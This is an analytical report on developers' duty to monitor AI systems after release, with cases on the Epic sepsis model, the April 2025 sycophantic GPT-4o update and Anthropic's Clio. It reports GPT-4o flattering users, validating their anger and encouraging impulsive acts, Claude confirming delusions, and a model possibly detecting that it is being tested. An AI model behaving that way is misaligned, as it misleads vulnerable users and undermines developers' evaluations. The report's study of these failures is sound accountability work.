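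*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) argues that the company would owe a duty to its users, while its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders. Delaware, where the relevant companies are incorporated, requires directors to keep the company within the law even if breaking it would be profitable. Tuch's example of a company with both sets of duties is BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers in December 2020. BlackRock owes fiduciary duties to those customers while its directors owe them to shareholders, and nobody considers this unworkable.

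This reply is convincing for duties that the law imposes. It helps Lange less, because directors who spend money on a purely moral duty can't say that the law required it. Lange also concedes a real conflict when companies design assistants to keep people using them. If a company can neither remove that conflict nor insulate its decisions from it, it must stop the conflicted activity, which could mean giving up its business model. Checking is much cheaper, because a company can count how many users show signs of dependence without losing any revenue. The large costs come only if it has to act on the count.

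### Dividing the duty among several companies

Developers and deployers both have to check for harm, and deployers have to tell developers what they find. Deployers are often closer to the harm, so they are better at noticing that something has gone wrong, but developers are better at noticing that it keeps happening. No hospital saw more than two of the six known Therac-25 overdoses, whereas the manufacturer, AECL, heard from all four hospitals where they happened.

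If many organisations contribute to a system, each can also assume that checking is someone else's job. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Wolf and colleagues quote, warns that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with 27 AI practitioners, from data labellers to builders of finished products. The interviewers found that the supply chain makes it easy for practitioners to disown responsibility both for the components they use and for what others do with their work. They compare this to Nike, which at first disclaimed responsibility for conditions in the sweatshops that made its shoes, on the grounds that a subcontractor ran them.

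Wolf and colleagues adapted one of Floridi's methods to decide how far back responsibility should go. Floridi starts from an outcome, maps the people and systems that produced it, and works backwards to give each a share of responsibility. He stops at the inputs, meaning the tools and decisions that already existed. Wolf and colleagues call this the fixed history model. It suits a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, because the compiler's makers have little to do with what other programmers write.

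In their chained history model, one input is software that an earlier group of people produced, and responsibility passes back to that group. In their example, the people who designed a Facebook programming interface share responsibility for how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused it. *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility*, a follow-up, allows chains of more than two links. This suits AI, where a product may rely on a modified version of a model that another company trained.

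Five features of the software help determine which model to use. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf applied them to AI in *When AI Moves Downstream* (2023).

| Feature | When responsibility reaches further back | Result for AI, according to Grodzinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | The software is far from basic machine functions | Not relevant |
| Risk | The risk is high | Chained history |
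| Sensitivity of data | The data could harm people | Chained history |
| Control over, or knowledge of, future users | The developer has little of either | Chained history |
| General or special purpose | The software has a special purpose | Fixed history |

Three of the four features favor the chained model, though the method has no rule for weighing them. Grodzinsky and colleagues call AI risky because it changes as it acquires new information, but many language models stay fixed between updates. Those models are risky for other reasons, so the result probably stands. Being general-purpose counts for less with a chatbot than with a compiler, because the chatbot writes the harmful answer itself.

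Both models assign responsibility for harm after it happens, and neither directly requires monitoring, but an example from Wolf and colleagues helps connect responsibility to monitoring. A company that sells paint is not to blame for a racist sign made with its paint. But if one of its spray paints turned out to be especially useful to vandals, and the company did nothing to discourage this, it could share some of the blame. The company would not know there was misuse to discourage unless it monitored how people used its products.

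The sources disagree about how control affects responsibility. Grodzinsky and colleagues think that a developer with less control over its users has more responsibility. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing software Drupal, takes nearly the opposite view in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. He holds model developers responsible for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Lange likewise assigns each duty to whoever has the relevant control, and parties that share the control share the duty.

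Separating a developer's duties before release from its duties afterwards resolves much of this disagreement. A developer is responsible for how much control it chooses to keep before release, even though afterwards it can do only what is still in its power. A developer that plans to give up control should therefore check its system more thoroughly beforehand. If less control simply meant less responsibility, companies could escape the duty by giving up control.

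### Privacy and contested harms

Monitoring gives the developer power over the people it is meant to protect. Lange acknowledges that the developer has to observe users more closely to find harms they can't see for themselves. A log showing which users are becoming dependent would be as useful to a marketing team looking for customers who are unlikely to cancel as it would be to a safety team. Techniques that let developers count problems without reading individual conversations reduce the intrusion, but the developer still learns where its users are vulnerable.

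A company could also use privacy as an excuse, designing its service so that it can't detect harm and then saying that it did this to protect users. Lange holds that the duty of care requires less of a company whose reason really is privacy, but that a company which chose the design to stay ignorant is evading the duty. Motives are hard to prove, though, and a company may have both. It may be easier to look at what else the company does. If it encrypts conversations but also surveys volunteers, investigates complaints and funds outside studies, it probably isn't trying to avoid finding out about harm.

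Another objection is that people disagree about what counts as a social harm. Some would call a widower's nightly conversations with a chatbot dependence, and others would call them comfort. Critics may not want a private company to decide who is right, especially for hundreds of millions of people.

This objection does not apply to injuries, suicides or psychotic episodes, which almost everyone agrees are harms. For contested effects, a developer can publish facts without judging them, such as how many users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours a day and whether those users see their friends less than before. Choosing what to count is still a value judgement, so the developer should not make that choice alone. Two of van de Poel's conditions would help with this, namely that democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment and that the people affected should be able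 to influence how it is monitored.

Finding a problem also doesn't give the developer unlimited authority to fix it. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for users. Although the developer announces the change in advance and expects to lose business from it, it may breach the duty of good faith, because users never agreed to let it impose its own view of how they should live. It could offer the change as a setting instead. The duty to check can therefore extend to effects that the developer has no right to correct on its own.

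### The incentive not to look

If companies are liable only for dangers they know about, they can gain by not knowing. A study that finds harm may force a company to make expensive changes, and the study itself can become evidence in court. In court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, school districts suing Meta alleged that the company dropped a 2020 study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

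If the law punishes only known dangers, a company can have a strong incentive not to look for them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot does serious hidden harm. A study that would settle the question costs $2 million. If the harm is real, fixing it costs $50 million, and leaving it in place would do $200 million of damage to users. Looking therefore costs the company $12 million on average, which is $2 million for the study plus a 20% chance of paying $50 million for the fix. Not looking costs the company nothing under such a law. Looking is better for society, because it costs $12 million and prevents an average of $40 million in damage.

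The most common proposal is to make companies liable for dangers they should have known about, meaning those a reasonable check would have found. But a company that doesn't check pays only if someone traces the harm to the chatbot and proves that such a check would have found it. If the probability of that is q, not checking costs the company an average of $40 million × q, and checking is cheaper only if q is above 30%. The probability may well be that high for a sudden, visible injury, but it is probably far lower for a small rise in depression across a million users, because only the company can read the logs that contain the evidence. Liability is therefore weakest as a remedy for the harms that gave the developer a special duty to check.

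Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it could have known about it, has a similar problem. Victims don't have to show what the company should have known, but they still have to prove that the chatbot harmed them, and the best evidence would be a study that the company never ran. Courts could reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer without adequate records would have to show that its product did not cause the harm. That would be harsh on small developers, who are often no better able than their users to prove what caused it.

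Lawmakers could instead penalise companies for failing to check, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would write into law Lange's claim that not knowing is itself a breach. An inspector would only need to show that the company had no serious monitoring, which is much easier than proving that a chatbot caused someone's depression. In the example, a penalty of more than $12 million, if it were certain to be imposed, would make checking cheaper than not checking.

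Developers could still comply by looking where they expect to find nothing. Lange would make this harder by having them write down in advance what they will do if they find a problem, and by letting independent reviewers examine the developers' decisions about what to monitor.

Lawmakers could also reduce fines for companies that find a problem themselves and report it quickly. The reduction should not apply to compensation, because victims would then receive less when a company reported its own problem. Lower fines would also do little to persuade a company whose main worry is the cost of the fix. The penalty for not looking seems the most promising of these remedies, because it is the only one that works even if the harm never comes to light.

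### Three cases

The duty is strongest for a chatbot that its developer hosts. The developer trains the model, runs the service and stores the conversations, so no separate deployer shares the work. The developer should watch for both emergencies and gradual changes across all its users, and name the people who must act on what it finds. The fiduciary argument offers little protection to someone who uses the chatbot once to convert a recipe, but that person is still part of the experiment.

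The duty is more divided if people reach the model through another company's product, such as a counselling app. The app company chose the counsellor's personality, told people they could rely on it, and can ask them how they are doing, so it owes its users most of the duties of care and candour. The model's developer may not know which messages come from the same person, so it can't notice when someone is getting worse. But it may supply a hundred such apps, and if three report the same failure, it may be the only company that can connect the reports. The developer should require its customers to report serious harms, and it should investigate those harms and tell its other customers what it finds.

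The app company may also modify the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that such changes can make a model more capable or compromise its safety features, so rules that bind only the original developer can fail. A company that modifies a model should at least repeat the checks that its changes may have invalidated.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because the developer cannot withdraw every copy or monitor how people use them. Lange leaves open whether anyone owes fiduciary duties to people who run such models themselves. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss a study of developers who worked on open-source deepfake software. Some denied any responsibility, arguing that their licence prevented them from restricting the software's use, that someone else would have built it anyway, and that software is only a tool. Others disagreed,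 and some took steps to make harmful uses more difficult.

Developers can respond to flaws in released software even when they can't see how people use it, as Drupal does. Buytaert argues that the project isn't responsible for what people publish on their websites. Its security team still accepts private reports of vulnerabilities, prepares a fix, and then tells site owners to upgrade. The developer of an open-weight model could similarly accept reports, test its own copy against newly discovered attacks and publish the results, although it can't force anyone to install a safer version.

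If another company downloads the model and offers it to the public as a chatbot, that company has the users and the logs, so it takes on the duty to monitor them. If someone runs the model alone on a laptop, nobody can monitor it. The developer knows this before it publishes the model, so it should test more thoroughly.

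## Checking how a released system performs

The field has not settled on a method for checking AI systems after release. For the report NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants, including model developers, deployers, outside evaluators and US federal officials. Participants said they lacked standards to monitor against, and one said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The workshops were in April and May 2025, so practice may have improved since.

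Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories, which for a chatbot might look like this:

| Category | Question | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How many answers about drug doses are right |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether users notice wrong answers |
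| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | New ways round its safety training |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Customers who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Whether heavy users see their friends less |

To check how a released system performs, a developer can state a claim about its performance, choose an outcome to measure, set a baseline, sample real use, compare groups of users, watch for drift, and act on the results according to a rule it wrote before seeing them. Effects on mental health and society need separate methods, and checking compliance depends on what the law requires.

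### The claim, the outcome and the baseline

"The assistant gives safe medical advice" is too vague to check, because a company could claim that almost any result supports it. A better version would be "When an adult describes the symptoms of a heart attack in English, the assistant recommends emergency care at least 99% of the time." This version specifies the users and the situation, and it includes a number that testing could show to be wrong.

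Claims are harder to write for general-purpose models. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, what such a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the product it is part of, so nobody can write a claim for every use. A developer can start with the uses it advertises and those where a mistake could injure someone.

The outcome measured has to be one that would look different if the claim were false. User ratings would be a poor choice for the heart attack claim, because someone the assistant wrongly reassures may be pleased with the answer. Having doctors read a sample of the conversations would be better. Finding out what happened to the patients would be better still, but a chatbot's developer can rarely do that. Participants in the NIST workshops complained about this lack of "ground truth", meaning reliable records of the right answer. They also mentioned the streetlight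 effect, the tendency to look where data is easy to get.

Results also need a baseline. A success rate of 97% might be better or worse than that of the previous model or a nurse on a telephone helpline. The most useful baseline is often what people would do without the system, because the comparison shows what the system adds.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

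Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The model's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

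Most of the gap came from how Epic defined and dated sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, describes two problems in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to the US government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

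The model looks even less useful given that doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged. It found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. The hospital would have had to deal with alerts on about 38 hospitalisations to find each of them.

Later studies mostly supported the finding from that one health system. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and got 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Another Michigan study, described in the university's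 *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, covering 227,091 hospital encounters. The new version did better at every site, and its results were in line with those Epic had found.

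False alarms are still common. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The new version is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site. They did not test whether the model saves lives.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the same model scored 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 on the same patients, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the score fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. The score did not fall when they used orders for antibiotics or blood cultures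 as the cut-off.

| Who measured | Version | Where | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Original | Three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Original | One health system | 0.63 |
| Patel and colleagues | Original | 11 sites, combined | 0.65 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Original | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic | Revised | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Revised | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
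| Dutta and colleagues | Revised | One system of nine hospitals | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition |

Epic's revised version fixed much of the problem. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Sampling real use

A developer cannot rely on complaints to measure how often its system fails. Participants in the NIST workshops expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. People who don't realise that an answer was wrong also won't report it. A random sample of real conversations avoids both problems.

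Reviewers can learn little about rare failures from a random sample. Suppose they read 3,000 random conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^3,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but they can't rule out a rate just under that. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, such a rate would mean nearly 100,000 failures daily.

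If reviewers find no failures in a large sample of n conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To lower that limit to one in a million, or 100 failures a day, they would have to read three million conversations without finding a failure. At five minutes each, this would take one person about 125 years of full-time work.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 200,000 a day. It also assumes that the conversations are independent, so reviewers would learn much less from 3,000 conversations with 100 heavy users than from 3,000 with different people. If the reviewers find one failure, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

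Automated graders can read far more than people can, but like the sepsis alerts, they can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous answer, and a grader catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless conversations. Out of 100 million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 100,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be real. Having people read the flagged conversations is a good way to find examples of a failure. To estimate how many failures the grader missed, the developer still has to test it on known failures or read some of the conversations it didn't flag.

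### Comparing groups of users

A system can have a high overall score and still work badly for one group. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the revised sepsis model scored 0.89 across everyone who came to the hospitals. More than two-thirds of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the model scored 0.75. A ward doctor who relied on the overall score would expect too much of the model.

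An alert setting that works in one health system can also fail in another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert at a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. They also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they saw no sign that it was independently worse for any group.

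A developer needs a larger sample to measure the failure rate for a small group of users. If teenagers have 5% of a chatbot's conversations, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of theirs. If the developer finds no failures in those 150, the upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate with teenagers is 2%, 20 times as high as the limit for all users. The developer can sample more of the teenagers' conversations, then correct for this when it calculates the overall rate.

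A chatbot's developer often does not know who its users are. One workshop participant noted that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. The developer can still compare the chatbot's performance across languages, countries and topics, and it can ask volunteers for more detail. It should expect some false alarms. If it compares 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse by luck. It can check a surprising result on a second sample before acting on it.

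### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by changes in its users, data or surroundings. It can happen even if the developer changes nothing. For example, a chatbot's advice about a drug becomes wrong when doctors learn of a new side effect.

A developer can detect some changes without grading answers, such as users starting to ask about a new topic, but it has to grade new samples to find out whether performance has changed. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know how to tell when a model has gone "stale" and how often to re-evaluate it. Rao and colleagues list both questions as unsolved.

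Each week, a developer can usefully grade a fresh random sample of conversations and the current system's answers to a fixed set of old questions. If only the fresh sample gets worse, the likely cause is a change in what users ask. If both get worse, the developer has probably changed the product, perhaps by editing the model's standing instructions. However, the expected answers to the fixed questions go out of date, and a model may detect that the questions are a test.

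Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's accuracy for every week from mid-March to the end of August 2024 and found no drift. The conditions favoured stable accuracy, since nobody changed the model and doctors could not see its scores.

Accuracy is harder to measure once doctors can see the scores. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis only if someone orders both antibiotics and a culture (a test for infection). An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the alert look correct. The researchers warned that this may have inflated their results, although the rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched versions. A useful alert can also count as a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, because the patient then never meets the definition.

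The cleanest way to measure the model's performance would be to run it without issuing alerts and compare its scores with patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues could not do this because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A developer should therefore measure a system's performance before people start to rely on it, since this kind of test may not be possible later.

### Deciding in advance what to do

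Participants in the NIST workshops asked for "deviation thresholds", meaning results bad enough to trigger a review or a correction. A developer should set these before it sees the data, because afterwards its staff will have reasons to explain away a bad result.

Suppose a developer claims that its assistant recommends emergency care in at least 99% of conversations about heart attack symptoms, and doctors grade 1,000 of these conversations every week. An assistant that just meets the claim would fail about 10 times a week on average. The developer could decide to investigate whenever there are 16 or more failures. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 5% of weeks, or two to three times a year. If the true failure rate doubled to 2%, the developer would have about an 84% chance of detecting the problem in any given week. A lower threshold or more frequent checks would catch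 problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

The developer could also decide to switch off medical answers after 30 failures in a week, and keep them off until it finds the cause. It should name the person who can order this, and keep an earlier version ready. If a type of failure can kill, the developer should investigate as soon as one case is confirmed.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

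OpenAI had no such rule when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with a model update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

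Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of abilities and behaviour. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of these tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems.

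Before OpenAI launched an update to one of its models, some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about the problem.

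The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. The developers had trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it partly by measuring user approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would likely pass. Workshop participants raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly only because it hosts the model itself. But the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions at scale*.

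Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

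OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an early measurement on a random sample of replies, in which sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This is the right kind of check because it measures a relevant outcome in real use and compares it with a baseline. But OpenAI gave only the percentage decreases, so readers cannot tell how many sycophantic replies remained.

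### How often developers find the problem first

It is unclear who discovered the fault in the ChatGPT update. OpenAI was monitoring the release, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users before the company withdrew the update. Researchers at a customer's hospital published an account of the problem with the original sepsis model.

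Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They excluded scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and similar cases. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the other 456.

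The study supports the conclusion that AI failures usually become public because someone outside the company noticed them. It does not show that companies find only one in 20 of their own problems, because a fault that a company notices and fixes quietly never enters the database. Companies could have found and fixed 10,000 problems in those years without changing the 5% figure.

Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 77.1% of the incidents lacked evidence of the monitoring that EU law requires for high-risk systems. They used software to search the incident reports for keywords and did not compare its results with experts' judgements. A news story about a wrongful arrest may not mention whether the developer was monitoring its system, so a missing keyword is weak evidence that the developer wasn't doing so.

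The researchers rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the others. This comparison is partly circular because the detection method was one of the rating criteria, which favored the internally detected incidents. The researchers also caution that 24 cases is a small sample, and that companies which monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

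Better evidence would have to come from inside companies, including those that have had no public failure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside assessors interview everyone from a company's leaders to its users, and examine how the company builds and monitors a system and what results the system produces. Such an assessor could have asked OpenAI why none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Kim and colleagues have tried their method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing assistance tool at a public agency, both much simpler to assess than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

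## Measuring effects on users and society

A chatbot can answer every question well while a lonely user gradually stops seeing their friends. The developer needs information about the user's life to discover this, but its logs contain only what people typed. Developers and researchers have tried to learn more by using software to analyze millions of conversations, surveying users, running experiments with volunteers, and collecting reports from people who think a system has harmed them. These methods mostly cover a system's users. Effects on other people, such as job losses, are more likely to appear in sources like employment statistics than in chat logs.

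### Analysing conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots very private things, so having staff read the logs would be a serious intrusion. There are also far too many conversations to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, built to get round both problems. Clio uses language models to turn conversations into descriptions of common patterns, in five steps:

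1. A model reads each conversation and notes its main attributes, such as the topic. Software counts simpler ones, such as the number of messages.
2. Software converts each topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups topics with similar numbers into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Clio sorts the clusters, of which there can be thousands, into a hierarchy. For example, help with writing a dark comedy goes under help with writing.
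5. Analysts explore the results on a kind of map, which they can colour by language, length or other attributes.

Clio has four privacy safeguards. A model leaves out private information when it summarises a conversation, and again when it summarises a cluster of conversations. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the cluster summaries and removes any that still contain private information, including details that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

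Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so few developers could claim that this kind of monitoring is too expensive. But it is much easier to recognise that a conversation is about web design than that someone has become dependent on a chatbot, so the 94% accuracy does not apply to measuring social impact.

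Anthropic applies fewer safeguards when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It drops the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In this way it found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

Even the full set of safeguards can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats and showed that an outsider could sometimes recover a person's medical history. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, and reported that the auditors it had brought in could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker and that only formal mathematical guarantees of privacy would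 be enough.

Clio also has blind spots that better engineering would not remove. The rule that protects small groups hides rare events, so a single disastrous conversation would never appear. Clio cannot prove that a harm is absent, and it has no data on what people did after they closed the chat.

### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might weaken people's own judgement. By their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

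The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A conversation had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if, for instance, Claude confirmed the user's delusion about a government plot.

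Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 and 300,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Because software accounted for about 40% of use, an overall average greatly understates the risk to people seeking personal advice.

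Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had already happened. Users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, or had sent messages it drafted and then regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds because users who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to report it.

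That is plausible, but false alarms would make the estimate too high. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 could produce the whole 0.048% even if there were no real cases. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since rating a "severe" case as "moderate" counts as agreement. It provides little assurance about rates below one in 1,000.

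Privacy rules also limited the researchers to studying single conversations, so they would have missed the slow changes across many conversations that concern Lange.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer that relies on user satisfaction could therefore make this problem worse while believing it is improving the product, much as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update. The share of rated conversations with such potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to newer models or a change in who left ratings.

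### Estimating how many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of each of three problems in a given week. The last column applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users, a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
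|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one of these groups, so the numbers cannot be added together. OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved. It acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people by mistake, but it did not publish error rates with the estimates.

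An invented example shows how much those mistakes matter. Suppose a classifier flags 0.20% of a chatbot's 100 million users as being in distress. It catches 80% of the people who really are in distress, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If the true prevalence is p, then

0.80p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.002

and p is about 0.125%, or 125,000 people. The classifier flags 200,000 users, of whom about 100,000 are in distress and 100,000 are not. It misses another 25,000 who are.

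The answer depends heavily on how often the classifier is wrong about people who are fine:

| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Estimated number in distress |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 188,000 |
| 0.10% | 125,000 |
| 0.15% | 63,000 |
| 0.20% | 0 |

In the last row, false positives account for every flag, so the chatbot could have no distressed users. The share of true cases the classifier catches affects the estimate less. If it caught 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise from 125,000 to 167,000.

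A developer could try to measure the rate of wrong flags by testing the classifier on people known to be well, but the test would have to be very large. Among 1,000 such people, a rate of 0.1% would produce one wrong flag on average and a rate of 0.2% would produce two, a difference too small to detect.

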